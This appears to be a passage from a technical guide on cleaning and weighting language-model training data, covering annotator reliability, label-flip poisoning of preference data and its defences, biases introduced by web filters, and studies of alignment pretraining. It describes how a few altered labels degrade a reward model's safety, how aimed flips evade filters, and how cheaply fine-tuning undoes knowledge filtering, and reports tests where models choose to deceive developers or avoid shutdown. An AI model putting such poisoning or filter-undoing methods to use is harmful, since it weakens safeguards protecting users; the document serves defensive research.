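An annotator who is biased on one topic can do more damage under weighting than under a simple majority vote. Suppose an annotator is right 95% of the time on most subjects but only 20% of the time on medical questions, which make up a tenth of the data. Their overall accuracy is 87.5%, which gives them a log-odds weight of 1.95. Two unbiased annotators who are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of only 1.69, so the biased annotator decides every medical label, and 80% of those labels are wrong. A simple majority vote would be right 57% of the time. If the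 biased annotator's weight on medical questions were based on their accuracy on those questions, it would be −1.39, and the weighted vote would be right 83% of the time.

Dawid and Skene's separate error rates do not solve this, because they vary with the true answer and not with the subject. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, notes the same limitation in models that give each annotator a single rationality parameter, which is fixed across all contexts. Reliability may also vary over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions systematically distort an annotator's labels. If everyone on a long shift tires in the same way, their errors are correlated, which violates the log-odds formula's assumption of independence.

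Annotators who coordinate violate the independence assumption. Suppose five people judge each pair on some topic. Three are honest and right 70% of the time, and two always give the same wrong answer. The majority is right only when all three honest annotators are, which happens 34% of the time, so an agreement-based model that starts from the majority vote starts with mostly wrong labels. Further iterations make the estimates worse because the two colluders never contradict each other. With enough data, the model estimates the colluders' accuracy at 100% and the honest annotators' at 30%. The correct estimates, 0% for the colluders and 70% for the others, fit the data equally well.

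Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model cannot tell truth from lies if too many annotators are adversarial, though none of their own datasets showed signs of sabotage. Questions with known answers can show which annotators are truthful, but only if the questions cover the affected topic. They can also reveal shared errors. Two independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time should both be wrong on only 4% of two-choice questions. If they are both wrong much more often, the developer should count their agreement as closer to one vote than two.

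### Defences against deliberately altered labels

A small group of annotators can noticeably affect a reward model. In *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), altering the labels of 0.5% of about 102,000 pairs clearly lowered a reward model's scores on safety tests but barely changed its scores on ordinary chat. Altering the same number of labels at random had no such effect. If all annotators label the same number of pairs, 0.5% is the share of one annotator in 200.

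Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose defences that don't try to identify the altered pairs. They study log-linear models, in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features and the model learns only how much each one matters. Flipping a pair's label then changes its DPO gradient by

β × (features of the chosen response − features of the rejected response)

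This shift is the same at every stage of training, because the weights that DPO gives a pair and its reverse, σ(−margin) and σ(margin), always sum to one. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each flipped label could do.

Trim-K filters out the K pairs with the largest possible shifts, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them exponentially smaller weights, with the smallest weight on the pair with the largest possible shift. For both methods, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any K flips can move the gradient from its value on clean data.

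The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With no defence, K flips can move the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest shifts divided by the number of pairs. The explicit limit for Trim-K adds two terms to this amount, so it is never tighter. A sharper version of the Trim-K limit can be tighter than the limit with no defence, but it depends on how much trimming would distort clean data, which the developer cannot measure without clean labels. The proofs also do not cover the neural networks used in practice, and they fail if K is too low.

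Yang and colleagues used 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit and altered 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. The table shows each model's KL divergence from one trained on clean labels, so lower is better. The penalty discourages movement away from the reference model.

| Method | Random flips | Flips on high-impact pairs | Flips aimed at a chosen outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
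| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K (filter) | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K (weights) | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO, which assumes random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

The filter works very well when the altered labels are exactly the ones it removes. It caught only 42% of the aimed flips, however, and also discarded many good pairs, which left the model worse off than with no defence. The penalty provided most of the protection against aimed flips, and trimming reduced the remaining distance by another 9%. Robust DPO, the correction for random flips described earlier, was the best method against random errors and the worst against aimed ones. A developer who expects sabotage should not rely on a method that has only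 been shown to work against random noise.

Under both deliberate patterns, the weighting method, Soft-Trim-K, fell between the filter and no trimming. On clean data, with K wrongly set to 30%, it did less harm than the filter, with a distance of 0.007 compared with 0.018.

In smaller tests on three datasets with 5% of labels altered, a more plausible level of sabotage, every method with the penalty ended up further from the clean model than plain DPO did. However, distance from the clean model does not directly measure answer quality.

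Shi and colleagues instead screen pairs by their content. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a reward model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They find the features that differ most between chosen and rejected responses, ask GPT-4o to rate how relevant each one is to safety, and keep 32. A pair scores highly if the chosen response activates the safe features more, and the unsafe ones less, than the rejected response does. The method drops the lowest-scoring pairs.

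Dropping the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 94.9 to 96.5 for one with 3 billion. Dropping 4% at random gave 93.0 and 94.3. Dropping more did not help, and Shi and colleagues suggest that larger cuts discard rare but informative borderline cases. The gains are modest, and because they come from the original data, they do not show that the screen would catch deliberate alterations. The features also come from a reward model trained on the same labels, which may have learned some of the errors. A developer who knows who labelled each pair could average the scores by annotator, since a consistently low average is stronger evidence of a bad annotator than one odd pair.

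### Caps, overlap and topic estimates

Reliability weights do not limit how many pairs one person labels. Someone who provides 2,000 of 20,000 labels has 10% of the influence even at an ordinary weight. Capping each person's total weight at the equivalent of 400 labels would give each of that person's labels a weight of 0.2 and reduce their share to 2.2%. If the person is honest, the effective sample size falls only from 20,000 to about 18,700. The cap needs no estimate of reliability, so it also limits bad annotators who pass every test. It doesn't stop someone with ten accounts, because the cap applies to each account separately.

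Randomly assigning several annotators to each pair makes it harder for a group to coordinate. If 5% of annotators belong to such a group, they control 5% of the labels when each pair has one annotator. With three per pair, they hold a majority on 0.7% of pairs, and with five, on 0.1%. Letting annotators choose their own pairs would remove this protection, because the group could concentrate on one topic. On a fixed budget, collecting five labels per pair instead of one means labeling a fifth as many pairs, so a developer could reserve the extra labels for topics where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

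Estimating reliability separately for each topic addresses the biased specialist, but it leaves few answers to judge each topic by. An annotator who has answered 50 known-answer questions may have seen only five medical ones, and getting one of those five right could be bad luck. A compromise is to start from the annotator's overall accuracy and let the topic record gradually override it. If the overall accuracy of 87.5% counts as much as ten answers, one right out of five gives an estimate of 65%, which reduces the weight on medical questions from 1.95 to 0.62. Four right out of 20 would lower the estimate to 42.5% and make the weight slightly negative. By then the developer has enough evidence to ask the annotator what is going wrong.

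## Checking what filtering web data removes

Web text and images have no annotators whose reliability could be estimated, so developers mostly clean them with classifiers and word lists. These filters also change properties of the data that they don't target. For example, if sexual material is more common in pictures of one group, or if the classifier makes more mistakes about that group, filtering out the material also removes a larger share of that group's pictures.

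### The DALL·E 2 filter and its repair

In 2022, OpenAI described how it filtered graphic violence and sex from the training data for DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The data was hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. OpenAI trained a classifier for each category, starting from a few hundred positive and negative examples, and had people label the images that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. It then set the cut-offs to catch nearly all the bad images, even though this also removed many good ones, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

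To test the filters, OpenAI trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the unfiltered data and another on the filtered data. The copy trained on filtered data produced less explicit content. But for the prompt "a ceo", it generated almost only men, while the copy trained on unfiltered data generated some women, though fewer than men. OpenAI suggested that web images may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

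Filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and "man" by 6%, so the ratio of mentions of women to mentions of men fell by about 9%. That seems too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. Either the loss was much larger in some contexts than in others, or the model amplified it.

OpenAI repaired the damage with density-ratio weights. It adapted a method from *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019), which estimates weights by comparing a biased dataset with a small reference dataset. Here the reference was the unfiltered data. As with the density ratios described earlier, a classifier learned to tell the two datasets apart, and its probabilities gave each remaining image

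weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

In OpenAI's example, a dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog photos, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining photos show cats, and doubling the loss on every dog photo restores the balance.

The classifier had to be weak. If a filter removes a share R of the whole dataset and a share f of one kind of image, the ratio for that kind is

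weight = (1 − R) / (1 − f)

With R at 5%, a broad kind of image that loses 14% gets a weight of 1.10. A stronger classifier might pick out a narrow kind, close to the filter's own target, that loses 95%. The remaining images of that kind would get a weight of 19, and they are the images most likely to be violent or sexual ones that the filter missed, so the weights would undo part of the filter. If a classifier were strong enough to learn the filter's exact rule, f would be zero for every image in the filtered dataset, because the filter keeps all of them. Each image would then get the same weight of 0.95, so the filter would still work but the repair would have no effect.

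OpenAI therefore used a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on top of a small version of CLIP, a network that relates images to text. The probe could recognise broad categories but could not predict whether the filter would remove a particular image. When each caption was given its image's weight, the changes in frequency for "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%, in opposite directions. The captions provide a fair test because the weights came from the images alone. Most of the other keywords that OpenAI checked also moved closer to their original frequencies, and a model fine-tuned with the weights behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data.

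The weights corrected only the bias that the filter had added, so the original surplus of male chief executives remained. They also can't restore anything the filter removed completely, because no examples of it are left to weight.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). It did this to get more training data and to reduce the bias against generating women. But an early version of the model tended to draw people who looked white, young and female, so a developer can't assume that loosening a filter will produce balanced output.

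### Who disappears from filtered text

Text filters have similar side effects, but the direction depends on the type of filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each, found the named people in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin. They then ran seven filters like those model developers use. The table shows the percentage of mentions that four of the filters removed.

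| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The first two filters, which target harmful text, remove a larger share of the women mentioned than of the men, while the last two, which target low-quality text, do the opposite. The quality filters change the overall balance more because they remove so much text. Among Western people, the word list reduced the number of women mentioned per man by about 2%, while the Reddit-based filter raised it by about 21%. A developer who checked only the filters for harmful text would miss most of the change.

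The quality filters were also poor at removing harmful text. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters had flagged.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* to four text filters and three guardrail models, which screen prompts and answers while a system is in use. They compared how often each flagged sentences mentioning different groups. The table shows the percentage of sentences flagged. It omits the fourth filter, HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% of the sentences about each group shown.

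| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words (filter) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| List of slurs (filter) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier (filter) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
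| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

All three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans more often than mentions of the comparison groups. Among the filters, only the list of sexual words did so consistently. The list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people because it contains few words used about transgender people.

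Stranisci and colleagues measured these rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the rates don't apply to web text in general. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the list of sexual words flags 10 in each. If other filters flag another 90 sentences about the second group and none about the first, the list's rate among flagged sentences is 100% for the first group and 10% for the second, although it treats the two groups identically. The figure of 99.3% for Central Americans may therefore mean only that when any filter flags a sentence about them, the list of sexual words nearly always does. The finding about women is better supported, because Stranisci and Hardmeier found the same pattern for a similar list when they counted all mentions.

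Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. This suggests that many of the flags were mistakes, but the sample included extra cases, by design, on which the systems disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary flagged text could be much lower. The students agreed 85% of the time, but they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance because both usually chose to keep the sentence.

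Some of the students' disagreements with the filters were about values rather than accuracy. The students marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removing them would make sex workers less visible. A developer has to decide which of these concerns matters more before calling a filter's flag an error.

### Restoring a group's share

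The choice between filtering and weighting affects how much a biased classifier reduces a group's share of the training data. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 texts about each of two groups, and a classifier flags 30% of the first group's texts and 10% of the second's. The developer can delete the flagged texts, give them half weight, or delete them and reweight the rest using density ratios. Deletion lowers the first group's share from 50% to 43.8%, so reweighting gives its remaining texts a weight of 50/43.8, or 1.14, and the second group's a weight of 0.89.

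| Treatment | First group's share of the weight | Flagged text's share of the weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 2,000 |
| Hard filter | 43.8% | 0% | 1,600 |
| Half weight for flagged text | 47.2% | 11.1% | 1,906 |
| Hard filter, then density ratios | 50% | 0% | 1,575 |

Giving flagged text half weight restores about half of the lost share but leaves the text with more than half of its original influence. This compromise is reasonable if most of the flags are mistakes, as the students' answers suggest, but not if the flagged text is dangerous.

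Density ratios restore the first group's full share without bringing back any flagged text, and they reduce the effective sample size by only 25 texts. However, they also give more weight to any bad texts the classifier missed in that group. If it missed 40 bad texts, all in the first group, their share of the weight rises from 2.5% to 2.9%.

However, groups with equal shares of the data may still have different topics covered. If the 300 deleted texts included every discussion of the first group's health, the model will train on more texts about the group's sport and politics instead. To restore the health coverage, a developer has to loosen the filter or find replacement texts.

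### Whether removal shapes values

Developers often filter web text, hoping that a model that never reads about bad behaviour will behave better. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with text about AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one version, they used a word-based filter to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. For others, they kept that discussion and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly.

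The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column but not those in the second. The last column shows results on the first column's scenarios after further training on instructions and preferences, with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

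| Training text | Covered scenarios | New scenarios | Covered, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, well-behaved AI added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Tice and colleagues point out that the good documents often show an AI system considering the harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model has hardly read about such choices. Adding bad examples throughout training also lowered misalignment after further training, perhaps because a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train away from it. That explanation would also fit the success of conditional training, which keeps bad text and labels it. But when the bad examples were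 added only near the end of training, the final misalignment rate rose to between 42% and 43%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering. The filter removed general discussion of AI, including descriptions of systems that behaved well, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a filter removed only the bad examples. The added documents also closely resembled the test, and each version was trained only once. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by two to four percentage points.

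The benefit may not extend far beyond such questions. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on models about the size of its o4-mini, which were then trained in reasoning. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still did best on the multiple-choice scenarios. In more realistic conversations, it was no more aligned overall than a model trained on documents about badly behaved AI, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. When the models were tested as agents, all three had about the same average scores.

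Later fine-tuning can also override what a model learned from such documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who assign ships according to a fair-trading charter instead of for maximum profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

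The other 98% of the examples gave no evidence either way, which made the 2% unusually influential. Even so, the result is a warning about filters that miss some bad examples. If a fifth of a fine-tuning set is bad and a filter catches 90% of the bad examples, the rest still make up more than 2% of the filtered set. A developer should therefore check which examples distinguish the wanted behaviour from the unwanted one, as well as how many bad ones are left.

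### Filtering out knowledge

The case for removal is much stronger when the target is dangerous knowledge, because a model can't easily work out the details of a laboratory method it has never read about. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a list of terms related to biological threats to remove 8% to 9% of documents. Their models, also with 6.9 billion parameters, lacked the targeted knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

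Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, got a more modest result using a classifier to filter out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random baseline, while preserving useful abilities.

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text, since a single paragraph may contain all the dangerous detail. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to mark medical tokens and gave those tokens zero weight in the loss. In one variant, they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder so the model couldn't see them. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering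 harmed the model's knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, hiding tokens reduced medical performance much more than filtering documents did. A model trained on unfiltered data could match the document-filtered model's medical performance with about a thirtieth of the computation, and the hidden-token model's with less than a seven-thousandth. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams.

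Rathi and Radford also found that filtering out knowledge need not make a model harder to control. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with hidden tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model can learn to refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar words. This also suggests why filtering suits knowledge better than values, because recognising an insult means detecting familiar words used in a hostile way, which is hard to learn without examples.

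Developers who filter out knowledge also need to check what the filter removed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed all viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. On average, the largest model became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. But most of that loss came from retroviruses, for which the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements fell by 0.34. The correlation fell by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza, one of the best-known threats, so an average over all viruses would have hidden the filter's failure there.

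The protection was also cheap to remove. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text.

### Comparing frequencies before and after

The basic check compares how common a term is before and after treatment:

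share before = documents containing the term / all documents

share after = total weight of documents containing the term / total weight of all documents

Deleted documents have a weight of zero, so the same formula covers filters, half weights and density ratios. Suppose a term appears in 2,000 of 100,000 documents, and a filter keeps 95,000 documents, of which 1,720 contain the term. The term's count falls by 14%, but its share falls by only 9.5%, from 2.00% to 1.81%, because the filter also removed other documents. If density ratios then give the documents with the term an average weight of 1.10 and leave the total weight at 95,000, the term's weighted share rises to 1.99%.

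This calculation should use the same weights as training, after any clipping or rescaling. If the training loss averages over tokens, the developer should also multiply each document's weight by its length. Otherwise a filter that mainly removes long articles about a group will look less harmful than it is.

The list of terms should include names for groups, the topics the filter targets, and harmless topics close to them, such as sex education or virology. Combinations of terms are worth counting too. When Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of people whose mentions were removed by the harm filters, the occupations of Western men matched those in the original data. Among Western women, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. Many of the removed mentions of Western women were therefore in the kind of content the filters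 were meant to catch, which the totals alone could not have shown.

Counting group names misses text by people who write in a dialect or about their own lives without naming their group. A developer can look for losses of such text by comparing how much text the filter keeps from different websites, or by running a dialect classifier on the data before and after filtering.

A rare term can lose a large share of its documents by chance. If a filter removes 5% of all documents at random, a term that appears in 50 of them has about a 1% chance of losing seven or more. A developer who checks 100 such terms should therefore expect about one to lose 14% or more by chance. Repeating the count on a separate sample will show which losses are real.

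Another useful check is to train two small models with the same settings, one on the data before treatment and one on the data after, and compare their outputs on the same prompts. If the outputs differ much more than the frequencies do, as they did for "a ceo", the list of terms is probably missing a combination that matters.

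## Checking whose judgments count when annotators disagree

Like a word list, a filter that keeps only the comparisons on which annotators agree removes topics from the data, in this case contested ones. Some of the disagreement on these topics is not error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, different interpretations and different values among the causes of disagreement.

A person's past ratings can help predict how they will differ from other annotators, which would not happen if disagreement were only random error. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Many of the prompts were deliberately chosen to be borderline. When GPT-4.1 was given one person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions of that person's other 50 ratings were off by 20 points on average, compared with 25 points when it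 was given everyone's average ratings instead. Part of this difference may come from how people use the scale.

### One split under four treatments

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, and a developer trains on this comparison with DPO. A majority label marks A as chosen, as if everyone had agreed. The loss keeps falling as the margin between A and B grows, so the model can become almost certain that A is better. A filter that requires 70% agreement drops the comparison. Agreement weighting keeps the majority label but multiplies the loss by 0.2, which is |2p − 1| when the share p of annotators who prefer A is 0.6. A soft label trains on both orderings, with a weight of 0.6 on A being better and 0.4 on B being better.

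The soft label uses the conservative DPO loss described earlier, with the share of dissenting votes, 0.4, in place of the assumed flip rate. This loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% preference for A. Training on all 100 judgments as separate preference pairs has the same effect.

At a margin of zero, agreement weighting and soft labels both push the model towards A with a strength of p − 0.5, or 0.1 here. The soft label stops pushing at a margin of 0.41, but the agreement weight never does, so a long enough training run can still leave the model nearly certain of A.

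The table applies the four treatments to some invented results.

| Question, with share choosing the more popular answer | Majority label | Filter at 70% | Agreement weight | Margin taught by soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help plan a robbery? (95%) | Full weight | Kept | 0.9 | 2.94 |
| Avoid swearing? (75%) | Full weight | Kept | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Discuss assisted dying? (60%) | Full weight | Dropped | 0.2 | 0.41 |
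| Give an opinion on abortion? (50%) | Arbitrary label | Dropped | 0 | 0 |

The filter removes assisted dying and abortion, so the model's behaviour on them depends on its earlier training and on whatever it generalises from other topics. Agreement weighting removes only abortion, but it gives assisted dying less than a quarter of the influence of robbery. Majority labels keep all four questions but remove the minority's answer to each. Soft labels also keep all four questions, and on abortion they train the model to favour neither answer.

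Agreement filters also keep some contested questions when there are few annotators. With three annotators per question, a 70% agreement threshold requires all three to agree. If the population is split 60 to 40 on a question, three randomly chosen annotators all agree 28% of the time, and in 23% of those cases they agree on the minority's answer.

Even soft labels do not record how strongly people feel. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, ordinary reward training on pooled judgments recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Stronger preferences get less weight in this average, so people's interests are not weighted equally even when every label is. The weight depends on the slope of σ, which is 0.20 for a quality gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 3.

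### The same ratings combined in five ways

Ali, Zhao and colleagues compared several of these treatments in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025). They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters for each response. Raters disagreed on 85% of the responses. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

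| Treatment of disagreement | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The unanimity filter did worst, but it also left the least data. If raters disagreed on 85% of responses, only about 260 responses remained, compared with 5,475 separate ratings when the researchers kept everything. Comparing averaging with keeping one person's rating is fairer, since both give one label per response. Averaging reduced toxicity over 50% more than keeping one rating did, so the other raters' judgments contained useful information. Keeping every rating separate reduced toxicity only slightly more than averaging.

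However, GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs, so the experiment measures how far each treatment moved the models towards text that GPT-4o-mini scores as harmless. Lower toxicity therefore does not show that a model represents its raters better.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before combining judgments, developers should check whether those judgments express preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of response and propose a treatment for each.

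| Kind of response | Typical sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | Very different ratings of something trivial | Exclude or reduce the weight |
| Opinion formed on the spot | Rating changes with the wording or with what the person notices | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
| Artefact of the measurement | High rating for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
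| Genuine preference | Stable over time and across wordings | Train on it and represent disagreement |

Researchers searched PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations rated by about 1,500 people from 75 countries, for cases in which a person had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 44 and classified 25 as showing no real opinion, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, and the researchers assigned the categories partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly care about the content.

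In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings of prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100 and a reworded version 0. But the average ratings of these two prompts differed by 15 points, so annotators may have seen a difference that the researchers did not. On four other pairs, where the researchers considered one prompt clearly worse, annotators rated the milder prompt at least 15 points higher in 8% of the comparisons.

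To test the effect on harm verdicts, they calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings

The paper splits the annotators at the median for consistency. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so filtering out the other half removes the more permissive raters. Because the halves are equal in size, this raises the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The paper describes a shift of over 13 points in mean ratings, but that is the gap between the halves.

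The figure given earlier for changed majority verdicts, 18.6% of prompts, also seems too high for the filter alone. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, filtering to only consistent annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only inconsistent ones changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two. Dropping a random half of the annotators would probably change some verdicts too, because so many of the prompts are borderline.

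Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each annotator's loss by reliability as a milder alternative to filtering, but leave open whether either improves a reward model. If the inconsistent half of annotators kept half its weight, the mean would rise by about 2.2 points, compared with 6.6 under filtering. The ratios also vary continuously, with no separate cluster of bad annotators, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so screening for particular groups could not replace the test.

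The ratio may also penalise careful annotators. Suppose that five prompts about self-harm range from a request for support to a request for instructions. An annotator who rates them all 90 has no variance within the theme, while one who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a lot. The second annotator looks less consistent but may have judged each prompt more accurately.

Another objection to excluding inconsistent people is moral, because they still have interests. Someone who gives unstable ratings to medical prompts can still suffer when a model refuses to answer a medical question. Excluding that person holds the data to a stricter standard without considering what they need. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A 75% of the time can express a weak preference worth training on, and that ratings they find incoherent may reflect unusual values. But if someone has no opinion about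 a reply to "Hello", including their score doesn't serve their interests.

A developer can respect both points by dropping responses instead of people. If a person's ratings of greetings are random but their ratings of medical advice are stable, the developer can drop the greeting ratings and increase the weight of the rest, so that the person keeps an equal total share. If a person's answers on an important subject are unstable, the developer can ask again in different words to give them another chance to express their view. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items between each original and its repeat. For 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250.

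### Keeping the spread of opinion

Soft labels keep a 60 to 40 split in the model's preference probabilities, but not necessarily in its answers. Because β multiplies the changes in log-probability, a margin of 0.41 with β at 0.1, a common setting, makes A about 58 times as likely relative to B as it was in the reference model. If A and B started out equally likely, the model will produce A in 98% of the cases where it produces either one. This is one way a method designed for diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to one, as *Hidden Consensus* warns.

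Distributional reward models predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides them into models that predict a mean and a variance, models that predict the probability of each rating category, and ensembles of several reward models. Mean-and-variance models have trouble learning from comparisons alone. If rewards are normally distributed, a 60% preference for one response fits a mean reward difference of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1, but also a mean difference of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. The paper adds coarse quality labels to distinguish between such cases.

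A mean and a variance also can't show that a population is divided into two camps. If half the annotators rate a joke 0 and half rate it 4, the average is 2, a rating nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tested a more flexible model on data with repeated human ratings, where disagreement often formed clusters or opposite poles. The model's predictions were more likely to have several peaks on examples where people disagreed most. These predictions help identify contested questions, but a developer still has to decide how the language model should answer them.

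Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train an ensemble of reward functions so that the share preferring each response matches the share of annotators who do. If 60% of annotators prefer response A, three of five reward functions should too. They prove that a small ensemble can represent a diverse population accurately, and their training method improved the match in experiments. The method doesn't require a record of who gave which label, but without one the ensemble can't show whether the 40% who dissent on one question are the same people who dissent on another. Each reward function also produces its own language model, so someone has to choose which users get which model.

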